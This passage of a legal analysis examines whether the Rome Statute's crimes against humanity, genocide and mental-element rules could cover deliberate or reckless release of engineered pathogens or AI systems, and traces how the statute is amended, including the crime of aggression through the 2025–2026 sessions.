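Murder and extermination are the obvious charges for causing a deadly pandemic. Murder requires that the accused caused at least one death. Extermination requires that the killing was, or was part of, a mass killing of civilians, and the *Elements of Crimes* notes that the accused can kill "either directly or indirectly". Extermination also covers inflicting living conditions calculated to destroy part of a population, such as a lack of food or medicine. Al Manassa gives the example of a cyberattack that disrupts food and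 medicine supply chains.

Some harms from biotechnology would not kill. A pathogen engineered to make people infertile could fall under enforced sterilisation, another listed act, which requires only that the accused deprived someone of reproductive capacity without medical justification or genuine consent. For paralysis, brain damage and similar injuries, prosecutors would probably turn to "other inhumane acts", the open-ended last item on the list.

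The best-known use of such a clause is to prosecute forced marriage. During Sierra Leone's civil war, fighters abducted women and girls and forced them to be "wives". Prosecutors at the Special Court for Sierra Leone, set up by the UN and the Sierra Leonean government, charged this as an "other inhumane act". The trial judges thought that sexual slavery already covered it, but in 2008 the appeals judges accepted forced marriage as a separate wrong because it imposed a whole relationship on the victim, not only sexual abuse. David Crane, the court's first chief prosecutor, told Shinge in *'When a state decides it can't win, it begins to punish civilians'* that the clause lets prosecutors respond to circumstances its drafters had not foreseen. The International Criminal Court followed in 2021, convicting Dominic Ongwen, a commander in Uganda's Lord's Resistance Army, of forced marriage under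 Article 7.

The Sierra Leone court's precedent on forced marriage has limits because that court's statute simply listed "other inhumane acts", whereas the Rome Statute covers only those "of a similar character" to the other acts on its list. According to the *Elements of Crimes*, "character" means both the nature of the act and its gravity, so an act does not qualify merely by being as dangerous or as immoral as murder. Forced marriage was close to enslavement and sexual slavery, and its perpetrators had already harmed identifiable victims, but building a dangerous AI system is not much like anything on the list. The accused must also have "inflicted" great suffering or serious injury, which rules out a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

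### The proposal for a crime of "mass destruction"

In *Mass Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity*, Lane, Liniova and colleagues (2026) consider whether it is better to use this clause or to add a new act to the list. They wrote the proposal for the Global Accountability Network, a group of international prosecutors and law students that Crane founded. They had in mind Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid and Israel's levelling of neighbourhoods in Gaza.

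The crime consists of destroying or disabling civilian objects essential to survival, dignity or security, such as homes, hospitals and water systems, or depriving civilians of access to them. Despite its name, it is not defined by the use of weapons of mass destruction or by mass death. The destruction must cause, or be meant to cause, great suffering or serious injury on a large scale. The accused must have intended the destruction or known that it was virtually certain, and it must have lacked military justification. The usual contextual elements of crimes against humanity also apply.

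A deliberate AI-run attack that shut down a country's power and water would fit this definition fairly well. A pathogen that killed a city's residents but left its buildings intact would fit badly, though murder and extermination already cover that case. When Shinge asked whether the crime would cover harm from autonomous and AI-driven weapons, Crane relied mainly on the law of war, saying that these weapons are tools and that whoever operates them must have a militarily necessary reason for choosing a target. The crime would not cover a company's reckless release of a pathogen or an AI system, because both the attack and the destruction must be intentional or nearly so.

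Lane and colleagues write that states could amend Article 7 to make mass destruction a twelfth crime against humanity, or prosecutors could charge it now under the article's clause on "other inhumane acts." The authors prefer an amendment because it would give the crime its own clear definition, but they concede that it would be slow and politically difficult. They argue that the Court's rulings provide "a clear legal foundation" for expanding crimes against humanity through the existing clause.

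The rulings the paper cites support its argument less well than it suggests. It uses the 2012 judgment against Thomas Lubanga as authority on what crimes against humanity require, but Lubanga faced only war crimes charges, for recruiting and using child soldiers, and the words it quotes from the case are those of Article 7 itself. The paper also attributes a test for other inhumane acts to the Katanga trial judges. Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice lists the crimes against humanity that Katanga faced at trial as murder, rape and sexual slavery, so those judges had no such charge to decide. The paper credits the Bemba "Trial Chamber" with saying that serious mental suffering can count as injury, but its footnote cites a 2009 decision by pre-trial judges, who decide only whether a case should go to trial. It also describes the Sierra Leone court as applying Article 7, when that court was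 applying its own, more loosely worded statute.

These mistakes do not defeat the proposal, since the treaty and the *Elements of Crimes* support much of what the paper says about the clause. Better authority for using the clause also comes from 2024, when the Court's judges issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military and defence figures over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The alleged crimes included other inhumane acts. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, but these warrants suggest that the existing clause can cover a good part of what the paper proposes.

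The proposed wording for the existing clause also goes beyond present law. It would cover destruction "intended to cause" great suffering, whereas the clause requires the accused to have inflicted suffering or injury. It also adds serious injury to "human dignity", which the clause does not mention. Judges could not accept these additions without rewriting the definition, but an amendment could include them. So the existing clause may be enough for new ways of deliberately hurting people, but a crime that does not require actual harm would need an amendment.

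### Why killing everyone is not genocide

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group "as such", and someone who tries to kill all of humanity has not singled out any group.

A prosecutor could try to get around this by arguing that anyone who means to kill all humans necessarily means to destroy every nation and religion, but judges would probably reject the argument, given the rule of strict construction. It is true in a sense, but it gives little effect to the words "as such", which require that the killer target the group as a group. It would also make the victims' identity almost irrelevant, although the whole definition depends on it.

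A pathogen designed to kill members of one ethnic group could be an instrument of genocide, but one designed to kill everybody could not, unless its makers also intended to destroy a particular group. Unlike crimes against humanity, genocide does not require an organisation or a policy. The *Elements of Crimes* requires either a manifest pattern of similar conduct against the group or conduct that "could itself effect such destruction". A lone virologist who released an ethnically targeted pathogen might therefore be guilty of genocide, but would commit neither genocide nor a crime against humanity by releasing one that killed indiscriminately. Later proposals for a crime of omnicide try to fill this gap.

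### The three test cases

The table applies the elements of crimes against humanity to the three cases, leaving aside the intent or knowledge that each underlying crime requires.

| | Deliberate release | Reckless release | Dangerous development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with multiple listed acts | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Widespread or systematic | Yes | Large scale, but no attack | No |
| Civilians as the primary target | Yes | No | No |
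| Policy of an organisation to attack | Probably | No | No |
| Knowledge of the attack | Yes, for those who knew the plan | No attack to know about | No attack to know about |
| Harm of a kind on the list | Murder, extermination | Deaths, but intent is a further problem | None yet |

The deliberate release is a strong case, because the group strikes several cities and has leaders and a plan. The main risk is that judges return to something like Kaul's view of organisations. The case would be much weaker if the police arrested the group the day before the release. The Rome Statute punishes attempts, but an attempted murder is not obviously part of an attack if no attack has begun. The provision on emerging attacks helps in prosecuting the first people to act, but may not help before anyone has released anything. National courts could try the plotters for conspiracy or attempted murder, so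 this gap matters most where those courts cannot or will not act.

The reckless release would not be a crime against humanity, whether or not recklessness is enough for murder, because it involves no attack directed against civilians and no policy to commit one. Lowering the mental element alone would not change that. Suppose instead that the managers keep the firm's AI system running for profit after it starts causing deaths, knowing that more people will die. They could no longer say that they had only taken a risk, but it would still be difficult to show that civilians were their target unless the deaths served some purpose of theirs.

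In the dangerous development case, the leaders' belief that they have a one in ten chance of ending humanity does not establish an attack, a target or a victim. A prosecutor might argue that people who live in real fear of what the firm is building have suffered serious mental injury, but the fear would have to result from an inhumane act committed as part of an attack on civilians. If the system later kills people, the case becomes one of reckless release and faces the same obstacles.

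## Intent, knowledge and the exclusion of recklessness

Even if states amended Article 7 so that a laboratory accident could count as an attack on civilians, a prosecutor would still have to prove the managers' mental state. Article 30 sets a demanding default standard for this that applies to every crime in the treaty.

The requirement of intent and knowledge applies separately to each part of a crime. The accused must mean to engage in the conduct. For a consequence, such as a death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". For a circumstance, such as the victim being a civilian, the accused must be aware that it exists.

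Managers who have read the safety reports know that the containment is failing, which is a circumstance. They can know this without being sure of the consequence, that someone will die.

### From purpose to negligence

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind roughly by how far a person wanted or expected the result.

| State of mind | Example | Enough under Article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A man opens a vial in a railway station in order to kill commuters | Yes |
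| Near-certainty | A soldier blows up a building to destroy it, knowing that there are civilians inside | Yes |
| Conscious risk-taking | A manager keeps a leaking laboratory open, knowing that people may die | No |
| Negligence | A manager never has the filters checked and so does not notice the leak | No |

*Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009) uses the soldier's case to show that a person can intend deaths, in the legal sense, without wanting them.

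Common-law countries call conscious risk-taking recklessness. *Mental Elements under Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Finnin, 2012) quotes the American Model Penal Code, which defines it as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. German law and some other continental systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, which usually also requires that the person accept the possible result or come to terms with it. Scholars disagree about how closely the two concepts match, but the Court reads Article 30 as excluding both.

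A person can intend to kill without expecting to succeed. Badar cites the US Supreme Court's view that people act purposely when they consciously desire a result, "whatever the likelihood" of it. A group that releases a pathogen in order to kill would therefore have the necessary intent even if it thought the pathogen had only a one in ten chance of spreading. This is slightly uncertain, because Article 30 requires knowledge as well as intent, and some ICC judges have described direct intent as including knowledge that the crime will result. Taken literally, that description would mean acquitting a sniper who expected to miss but hit the target, which the drafters can hardly have wanted.

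### How the Court fixed the threshold

The first judges to interpret Article 30 set the threshold lower than it is now. In January 2007 they sent Thomas Lubanga to trial for recruiting and using child soldiers, and held that intent included conscious risk-taking. If the accused knew that a crime was substantially likely to result and went ahead, judges could infer that the accused had accepted it. If the risk was low, the accused must have "clearly or expressly accepted" that the crime might result. SáCouto and Cleary (2010) object in *Modes of Liability and the Mental Element* that the judges relied only on the practice of the UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, whose statutes did not define the mental element.

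Another panel rejected this reading in the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), on the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba. It held that the accused must see the consequence as a "virtual certainty", meaning that it will follow unless something unforeseen or unexpected prevents it. The panel found that Bemba lacked this state of mind, so it refused to send him to trial as a joint perpetrator. It sent him to trial only as a commander, under a separate rule that covers military leaders who "should have known" what their troops were doing.

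In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012), the Lubanga trial judges agreed with the Bemba panel but made the standard less clear by explaining it in terms of risk, though they added that "a low risk will not be sufficient". The Katanga judges stated the standard more clearly in March 2014, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal information service. They required "near but not absolute certainty", and said the accused must find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the consequence will not occur.

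In December 2014, the judges in Lubanga's appeal settled the matter by holding that Article 30 requires virtual certainty, which the Prosecutor's Office had disputed. They also held that the trial judges should have avoided the word "risk" (International Criminal Court (2014)). They still upheld the conviction. Lubanga had planned to build an effective army, which is not in itself a crime, but in the circumstances the plan was virtually certain to involve recruiting children under 15. A company's plan to make money could meet the same test if its leaders knew that carrying it out was virtually certain to kill people.

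### The arguments over the wording

The best argument for the strict reading is that Article 30 refers to a consequence that "will occur", not one that may occur. The French text uses the equally definite *adviendra*. Finnin traces the phrase "in the ordinary course of events" to the English Law Commission, which used it in a 1989 draft criminal code to mean near certainty.

The drafting history also suggests that the treaty excludes recklessness. A 1996 draft contained almost the same words on consequences as the final treaty, followed by a separate paragraph on recklessness. That paragraph was in brackets because negotiators had not agreed on it, with a note that recklessness and *dolus eventualis* needed further consideration. At Rome, negotiators kept the wording on consequences and deleted the bracketed paragraph. Roger Clark, who took part in the drafting, later wrote that both concepts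 "suffered banishment by consensus".

The deletion is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the paragraph would have defined recklessness only for crimes whose definitions used the word. According to SáCouto and Cleary, the negotiators dropped it because none did, and removing an unused definition does not settle what "intent" means. But if the negotiators had thought that intent already covered conscious risk-taking, they would have had little reason to write a separate paragraph about it.

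Supporters of the broader reading rely mostly on other legal systems. Badar surveys countries where *dolus eventualis* is enough for intentional crimes and proposes including it in Article 30, but this is a better argument for amending the treaty than for reading *dolus eventualis* into it. Earlier tribunals give only mixed support. According to the Case Matrix Network, trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal disagreed about whether recklessness or gross negligence was enough for extermination, while those at the Yugoslavia tribunal required actual intent. The Bemba panel also relied on the rule of strict construction and did not want to broaden Article 30 just to make more people liable.

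### A one in ten chance of mass death

Suppose the leaders of an AI company think their new system has a 10 per cent chance of killing a large part of humanity. They release it and the deaths follow. The leaders did not mean to kill anyone, so the prosecution would have to show that they were aware the deaths would occur. A belief that there was a 10 per cent chance of the deaths falls far short of that standard. Under the 2007 test the prosecution might have won this point, since leaders who wrote down the figure and released the system anyway had arguably accepted the possibility expressly.

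The Court has never put a number on virtual certainty. A 51 per cent chance is clearly too low. Seventy per cent probably is too, because the Bemba panel treated the Yugoslavia tribunal's test of whether a crime was the "most likely" result as an example of conscious risk-taking. Even at 90 per cent, the leaders have foreseen a one in ten chance that everyone survives, so survival would hardly be unexpected in the sense the judges meant. The threshold is perhaps around 99 per cent, although judges would more likely ask whether the leaders saw any realistic way the deaths might not happen.

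The required awareness depends on what the leaders themselves believed. If they sincerely put the risk at 1 per cent when all the evidence suggested 99 per cent, they would lack that awareness. However, the more absurd the estimate, the less likely judges would be to think it sincere.

The number of potential victims makes no difference to this test. A bomber who is 99 per cent sure of killing five people meets the standard, but someone who takes a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people does not, even though the expected number of deaths is 800 million rather than about five.

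Repeating the gamble could change the legal result. If each release carries an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 per cent for ten releases and just over 99 per cent for 44. Leaders who committed themselves in advance to all 44 would be virtually certain of causing a catastrophe. Judges might assess the series as a whole, as they did with the plan that Lubanga and others carried out over a long period. But if 44 rival companies each made one release, no leader would meet the standard, even though the total danger would be the same.

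AI also makes near-certainty harder to prove, because even its makers and users may not be able to predict what it will do. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, gives the example of an operator who approves an AI system's list of military networks without time to check it. If the system then attacks a civilian network, the operator has probably not committed the crime of attacking civilian objects. However, *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) notes an argument that knowledge may be enough where someone trains a system for one environment and uses it in another where it predictably fails.

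Managers might also try to avoid finding out, for example by telling safety staff to stop writing reports. A 1996 draft of the treaty treated such wilful blindness as a form of knowledge, but the negotiators dropped those words before the Rome conference. Badar regards it as unsettled whether wilful blindness counts as knowledge under the treaty. English courts treat people who deliberately shut their eyes to the obvious as knowing it, but on Badar's account this applies only to someone who is virtually certain of the truth, so it would not cover managers who merely suspected that something was wrong.

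### How a new crime could set a lower standard

The exception in Article 30, "unless otherwise provided", allows for crimes of recklessness. According to Donald Piragoff and Darryl Robinson, whom SáCouto and Cleary quote, the negotiators could not agree on a general definition of recklessness and left it to be included where necessary in the articles on individual crimes. Some war crimes in the treaty require that the accused act "wilfully" or "wantonly", words that the Yugoslavia tribunal has read as including recklessness. The proposed crimes of ecocide and postericide would use the same exception to set lower standards of fault.

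A lower standard would be safest in the treaty itself, rather than in the Elements of Crimes. The Elements require only that someone who recruits a child soldier "should have known" that the child was under 15. The Bemba panel assumed that the Elements could lower the standard, but Lubanga's trial judges noted the question and left it open. The amendment should also state that the lower standard applies to people who act together. The 2007 judges held that the "should have known" standard did not, because joint perpetrators must all be aware of the likely crime and accept it. SáCouto and Cleary found no compelling support for this exception, but a board of directors would invoke it.

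The exact definition of recklessness would matter a great deal. The 1996 draft required that the accused know of a risk and know that it was "highly unreasonable to take". An optional third condition was that the accused be "indifferent" to the possible result. Leaders who hope that their AI system will not kill anyone are not indifferent, so they could not be convicted if the third condition applied. Even without it, they could say that they thought the risk was reasonable, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise have built the system first. This defence would be weaker under the Model Penal Code, which compares their conduct with that of a law-abiding person rather than letting them judge whether the risk was justified.

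### Attempts and danger without harm

Charging attempted murder or extermination in the dangerous development case, where nobody dies, would require the same state of mind as charging the completed crime. In the case of Abdallah Banda and Saleh Jerbo, two rebel commanders accused over an attack on peacekeepers in Darfur, the judges explained that in an attempt "the objective elements are incomplete, while the subjective elements are complete". Leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe do not have the state of mind required for murder, so they do not have it for attempted murder either.

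The leaders' hope for a safe outcome is a further obstacle, because Article 25 covers attempts only when the crime fails for reasons outside the person's control. Even someone who set out to kill is not punished for attempt if they completely and voluntarily gave up the plan.

A prosecutor would therefore need a general endangerment offence, which the treaty lacks. According to Clark, most of those who drafted the mental element were uncomfortable with liability based on recklessness. Since they hesitated to punish people for recklessly causing deaths, they were unlikely to criminalise risks that killed nobody. The treaty does contain a few narrower offences that don't require the harm to occur. Publicly inciting genocide is punishable even if no genocide follows, and one war crime covers medical experiments that seriously endanger a prisoner's health.

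Article 30 would not rule out an endangerment offence. Finnin cites scholars who think that a "consequence" can be a danger as well as an injury. If a new crime consisted of creating a substantial risk of mass death, leaders who believed their actions carried a 10 per cent risk would know they were creating it. They could then meet the ordinary standard of near-certainty about the risk, though not about the deaths. States could therefore keep Article 30 as it is and change only what the accused must know about. They would still have to decide how large a risk counts as substantial and when, if ever, creating one is justified.

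### Whether to lower the standard

Much of the case for a high standard concerns the seriousness of calling someone an international criminal. Chatham House argues that the gravity of the label weighs against liability without fault. The jurist Antonio Cassese thought genocide, crimes against humanity and aggression were so grave that they presupposed intent and knowledge, although he regretted that the Court could not try reckless war crimes. SáCouto and Cleary suggest leaving some less deliberate war crimes to national courts, so that the Court can use its limited resources on people who acted with intent and on commanders.

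Punishing recklessness also raises a fairness problem, because a risk that sensible people once disputed can look obvious after a disaster. The Court's judges are not well placed to decide how much danger justifies a vaccine programme or an AI system, and companies could not easily tell in advance which risks the judges would later call unjustified.

These are good reasons to keep the general rule, but weaker reasons to apply it to risks of billions of deaths. Someone who knowingly risks that many lives for profit seems at least as blameworthy as a soldier who kills a few civilians as a side effect of destroying a building. Relying on national courts is also less reassuring when the state approved or paid for the project. A definition limited to very large and clearly unreasonable risks would leave ordinary accidents to national law.

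Some proposals would go further than recklessness. Coco suggests that including negligence could hold people to account for designing or deploying AI without enough care. He also discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal of strict liability, which requires no fault, for "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks. Carpenter would consider how great the risk is, whether reasonable care could eliminate the harm and how unusual the activity is. These factors could help decide which activities a new crime should cover, but they are a poor substitute for fault when the penalty may be life imprisonment.

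A recklessness standard could also discourage companies from assessing risks and recording them honestly. The leaders who wrote down "10 per cent" would have given the prosecution its best evidence, while competitors who never asked about the risk could deny knowing of it. States could counter this by requiring assessments and punishing failures to do so, but that would probably work better through a national regulatory offence than an international crime.

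## How the Rome Statute is amended, and the crime of aggression since 2010

If States Parties wanted the Court to punish recklessness or endangerment, they would have to add a new definition to the Rome Statute, using the amendment procedures in Articles 121 to 123. Aggression is the only crime they have given its own article by amendment, and the Court could not prosecute it until twenty years after the Rome conference.

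### From proposal to adoption

Any State Party can propose an amendment, but companies, campaign groups and non-party states would need a member government to sponsor theirs. Under Article 121, which Public.Law's *Rome Statute* reproduces in its current form, the sponsor sends the proposal to the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who circulates it to all members. The Assembly of States Parties must then wait at least three months before it can take up the proposal.

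The Assembly first decides whether to consider the text, which needs only a majority of the states present and voting, or 63 if all 125 members vote. The Assembly can then deal with the text directly or call a Review Conference, a special meeting on amendments. Any member can also request a Review Conference under Article 123, but a majority of all members must approve the request.

Adopting an amendment is harder. States Parties first try to reach consensus, in which no state formally objects. If they fail, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of all States Parties, or 84 states. Abstaining or sending no delegation therefore has the same effect as voting no, and 42 states can block an amendment by doing either.

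Most of the discussion takes place beforehand in the Working Group on Amendments, which considers proposals and makes recommendations to the Assembly. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Working Group on Amendments*, Belgium formally proposed a set of weapons amendments in July 2017 and Switzerland proposed one on starvation in August 2019, and the Assembly adopted each in the same year. Belgium had been promoting an earlier version of its amendments since 2009.

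Article 122 sets out a simpler procedure for amending purely institutional provisions, such as how long judges serve, and it cannot be used to add a crime. These amendments bind every member six months after adoption, without ratification by any government.

### Whom an amendment binds

For all other amendments, adoption only opens the amendment for ratification, in which each government formally consents to it, usually after its parliament has agreed. The next step depends on which part of the treaty the amendment changes.

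Under the general rule in Article 121(4), an amendment binds all States Parties, including any that voted against it, one year after seven eighths of them have ratified it. A state that has not accepted the amendment can then leave the Court immediately, without the usual year's notice, if it does so within a year of the amendment taking effect. This rule would apply to a change in the general mental element in Article 30, or to an amendment of Article 25 that let the Court try companies.

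Article 121(5) sets a different rule for amendments to Articles 5, 6, 7 and 8, which list the crimes and define most of them. These amendments bind only the states that accept them, starting a year after each state ratifies. There is no minimum number of ratifications, so an amendment can take effect for a single state. But the Court may not try anyone for a new crime committed by a national of a State Party that has not accepted the amendment, or on that state's territory.

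This exemption makes the Court's reach much narrower than for the original crimes. Normally the Court can try a case if either the accused is a national of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. Suppose Germany accepts a new crime of reckless release and Japan does not. The Court could not try a Japanese executive for a leak in Germany, or a German executive for a leak in Japan.

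The table gives the number of states needed at each step, for the present membership and for the 118 members that would remain after the pending withdrawals.

| Step | Requirement | With 125 members | With 118 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take up a proposal | Majority of those present and voting | At most 63 | At most 60 |
| Hold a Review Conference at a member's request | Majority of all members | 63 | 60 |
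| Adopt without consensus | Two thirds of all members | 84 | 79 |
| Bind every member under the general rule | Seven eighths of all members | 110 | 104 |
| Take effect under the rule for Articles 5 to 8 | Ratification by each state for itself | 1 | 1 |

A 2025 report of the ICC Assembly of States Parties gives the seven-eighths threshold as 109, but the exact figure is 109.375, so 109 ratifications would not be enough. Under the general rule, 16 of the present members could block an amendment indefinitely by not ratifying it.

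The exemption in Article 121(5) mentions only States Parties, so read literally it does not protect people from countries outside the Court. An American executive could then face trial for the leak in Germany, although a Japanese executive could not. States avoided this result in 2010, when the Review Conference extended the ban on poison and expanding bullets to civil wars. Its resolution recorded an understanding that non-party states would have the same exemption as members that had not accepted the amendment.

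That understanding covered one amendment and is not part of the treaty, so states could omit it from a resolution on a new crime, though they would probably come under pressure to include it. If they included it, the Court could not try American or Chinese executives for the new crime merely because the harm occurred in a country that had accepted the new amendment.

### Which rule would govern a wholly new crime

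A new crime might not come under Article 121(5), the rule for amending Articles 5 to 8. A crime with its own definition would normally go into a new article, and Article 121(5) does not mention new articles. The general rule covers everything that Article 121(5) does not, so an opponent could argue that a new crime needs 110 ratifications before it has any effect.

The best reply is that adding the new crime would amend Article 5 in any case, because the crime would have to go on that article's list. The special rule also seems to exist so that states do not become subject to crimes they never agreed to. It would be strange if a government could refuse to be bound by a new war crime covering one kind of bullet, but not by an entirely new category of crime. The text of the Statute in the University of Minnesota's *Final Clauses* gives this argument some historical support. Unlike the current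 version, it applies the special rule only to amendments to Article 5, which suggests that the list of crimes was the drafters' main concern.

Aggression is a helpful but not decisive precedent. The Kampala amendments put the definition in a new Article 8 *bis* and the rules on jurisdiction in new Articles 15 *bis* and 15 *ter*. They also changed Articles 9, 20 and 25, none of which the special rule mentions. States nevertheless treated the whole package as binding only those that accepted it. But Article 5 had listed aggression since 1998, with an instruction to define it later, so the amendments did not add an entirely new crime. The other amendments to the definitions of crimes added items within Article 8, where the special rule plainly applies. The pending proposal on ecocide, which would add an entry in Article 5 and a new article, may be the first real test of whether the special rule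 covers an entirely new crime.

The special rule seems the more likely choice for a new crime, because the crime's supporters would not want to wait decades for it to take effect and its opponents would not want to be bound without consenting. Drafters could reduce the uncertainty by putting everything they need into the definition of the crime. The definition can include a lower mental element, because Article 30 allows exceptions, but criminal liability for companies would require changing Article 25. Drafters could also add the crime to Article 7 as another crime against humanity. That would clearly bring it under the special rule, but a prosecutor would then have to prove an attack on civilians and a policy behind it.

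### Aggression from Rome to activation

The Rome conference had left the definition of aggression and the role of the Security Council for later. The members settled both by consensus on 11 June 2010 at the Review Conference in Kampala, Uganda.

The Kampala definition covers planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression that is, by its character, gravity and scale, a "manifest violation" of the United Nations Charter. Its list of acts, taken from the General Assembly's 1974 definition, includes invasion, blockade and "the use of any weapons by a State against the territory of another State". A government that attacked a neighbour with an engineered pathogen or an AI-controlled weapon could therefore commit aggression. The act of the private group in the deliberate release would fall outside the definition unless a state had sent the group or was substantially involved.

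The crime of aggression covers "planning" and "preparation", but the Elements of Crimes require that the act of aggression actually took place. Leaders who draw up plans for an invasion and then abandon them have not committed the crime. The two words therefore do not offer a model for punishing dangerous development before any harm occurs.

The Kampala conference delayed the Court's jurisdiction over aggression until three conditions were met. Thirty states had to ratify the amendments, a further year had to pass, and the members had to decide again after 1 January 2017, by the same majority as for adopting an amendment. The thirtieth ratification came in 2016. In December 2017 the Assembly agreed by consensus to activate the jurisdiction from 17 July 2018.

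### Why the Court can reach so few cases of aggression

Article 15 *bis* governs cases that a State Party refers to the Court or that the prosecutor opens without a referral. It excludes aggression by non-party states, so the Court can charge Russians with war crimes in Ukraine but cannot charge Russia's leaders with aggression. A State Party can also opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over aggression it commits by making a declaration.

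States disagreed about whether the Court had jurisdiction over aggression by members that had neither ratified the Kampala amendments nor opted out. Article 15 *bis* allows jurisdiction over aggression by "a State Party, unless that State Party has previously declared" otherwise, which could be read as including those members. Other states relied on Article 121(5), which exempts members that have not accepted an amendment. The 2017 decision adopted the second view. Unless the Security Council refers the case, both the attacking state and the state attacked must have ratified the amendments.

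In July 2025, 49 of the 125 members had ratified the aggression amendments. There are 15,500 possible pairings of an attacker and a victim among the members (125 × 124), and both states had ratified in 2,352 of them (49 × 48). The Court could therefore reach aggression in at most 15 per cent of the pairings. This figure counts every pairing equally, however likely a war between the two states is, so it does not estimate the share of actual wars the Court could reach.

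Even in those cases, the prosecutor must notify the United Nations and find out whether the Security Council has determined that an act of aggression occurred. If it has, the investigation can go ahead. If six months pass without such a finding, the prosecutor needs permission from the Court's pre-trial judges. Article 15 *ter* does not require state consent when the Council refers a situation.

The Court had opened no investigation into aggression by July 2025, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025). This is weak evidence about whether the definition works, because so few conflicts could come before the Court. It does show that states can agree on a crime and then attach conditions that leave it unused.

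### The special session of July 2025

The Kampala conference decided that states should review the amendments seven years after the Court's jurisdiction over aggression began. They met for this purpose at the United Nations in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025.

Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu had submitted an amendment on 4 April that would apply the same jurisdictional rules to aggression as to the Court's other crimes. The Court could act if either the state where the crime took place or the state of the accused's nationality had accepted the aggression amendments. The proposal would also abolish the opt-out and allow the Court to try nationals of non-party states. With 49 ratifications, the Court's jurisdiction would grow from 15 to 63 per cent of possible pairs of attacking and victim states. A group of 37 states, including the five sponsors, supported the idea.

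The sponsors argued that victims of aggression deserved the same access to justice as victims of genocide or war crimes. Some delegations also feared that different states would end up under different rules, and that delay would make this harder to fix.

Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom led the opposition. They wanted more time and a text that everyone could accept. Other delegations defended the opt-out as part of a hard-won compromise, or doubted whether a state that had never accepted the Kampala amendments could fairly become subject to the new rules. Some governments also worried about having to change their national laws.

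The choice between the two rules on ratification caused much of the difficulty. To reassure other states, the sponsors stressed that they were changing jurisdiction and not the definition of aggression. But this also suggested that the general rule applied, which requires ratification by seven eighths of members. The Kampala amendments had received 48 ratifications in fifteen years, so a requirement of 110 looked hopeless to some delegations. The general rule could also have the absurd result that, once enough states had ratified, the new rules on jurisdiction would bind members that had never accepted the definition of the crime.

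Liechtenstein tried to avoid these problems with a draft resolution that made the amendment binding only on states that accepted it. Some delegations thought the members could design such a procedure, as they had largely done at Kampala. According to the 2025 report of the ICC Assembly of States Parties, one response was that only a consensus decision could count as an agreed interpretation of the treaty. If that is right, a two-thirds majority could adopt a new crime but could not settle a disagreement about how it enters into force. Supporters of an AI crime would face the same problem if they attached special jurisdiction rules to the crime.

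The opponents submitted their own draft on 27 June, ten days before the session. Its first version delayed a conference until an unspecified share of members, possibly two thirds, had ratified the Kampala amendments. The final version limited the delay to seven years if that share was not reached sooner. Most of the states that spoke in the negotiations favoured the sponsors' approach, according to *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*, a daily account by the Coalition for the ICC, a network of campaign groups. The United States, attending as an observer, threatened action against the Court over unrelated investigations.

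On 9 July the members agreed by consensus to aim to strengthen the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, but they did not adopt the amendment, and nobody forced a vote on it. They scheduled a two-day meeting in New York in 2027 and a special session there of up to five days in 2029 to consider the proposal again. A new subgroup was to report every year in the meantime.

It is hard to know whether the sponsors could have won a vote. They needed 84 states, and a majority of the states that speak in a debate may be well short of that number. A narrow win might also have been of limited use if the states that voted against the amendment refused to ratify it. Still, the opponents got a four-year delay with far fewer than the 42 states they would have needed to block the amendment in a vote.

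The subgroup has since begun its work. The Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression (GIPA, 2026) reported that the subgroup heard two legal experts on 23 April 2026. Claus Kress spoke about the definition and the conditions for jurisdiction, and Jennifer Trahan spoke about the separate roles of the Court and the Security Council.

The Assembly held its regular session from 30 November to 7 December 2026. The session was planned for New York, but the organisers moved it to The Hague because American sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). The same problem could affect the meetings planned for 2027 and 2029. Reuters reported no new amendment from the session. The members' main resolution, on contacts with the United States about the sanctions, reaffirmed the existing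 treaty, including the power to prosecute sitting heads of state.

### How quickly states ratify

States have ratified amendments very slowly and at a fairly steady rate. The figures below come from a 2024 report of the ICC Assembly of States Parties and are as of 12 November that year. The yearly averages are calculated from them.

| Amendment | Adopted | Ratifications | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
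| Poison and expanding bullets in civil wars | 2010 | 46 | 3.2 |
| Aggression | 2010 | 46 | 3.2 |
| Deletion of Article 124 | 2015 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Biological weapons | 2017 | 22 | 3.2 |
| Starvation of civilians in civil wars | 2019 | 18 | 3.7 |

Article 124 let new members exclude war crimes from the Court's jurisdiction for their first seven years. The amendment deleting it is the only one in the table under the general rule, and after nine years it had about a fifth of the ratifications it needed. Few governments would have had strong reasons to oppose the deletion, so ratification was more likely slow from a lack of urgency than from principled resistance.

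The aggression amendments progressed faster at first, reaching 30 ratifications in six years. An amendment backed by an organised campaign from the start may therefore progress faster than the long-run averages suggest, at least until the most willing states have ratified.

### A timeline for a crime proposed in 2027

Suppose that a State Party submits a complete definition of a crime of reckless release in March 2027, covering both engineered pathogens and AI systems. The dates below rest on several assumptions:

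- The Assembly continues to meet every December.
- The seven pending withdrawals take effect and no state joins, leaving 118 members.
- In the fast case, the Assembly adopts the text in its first year, as it did with the Belgian and Swiss proposals.
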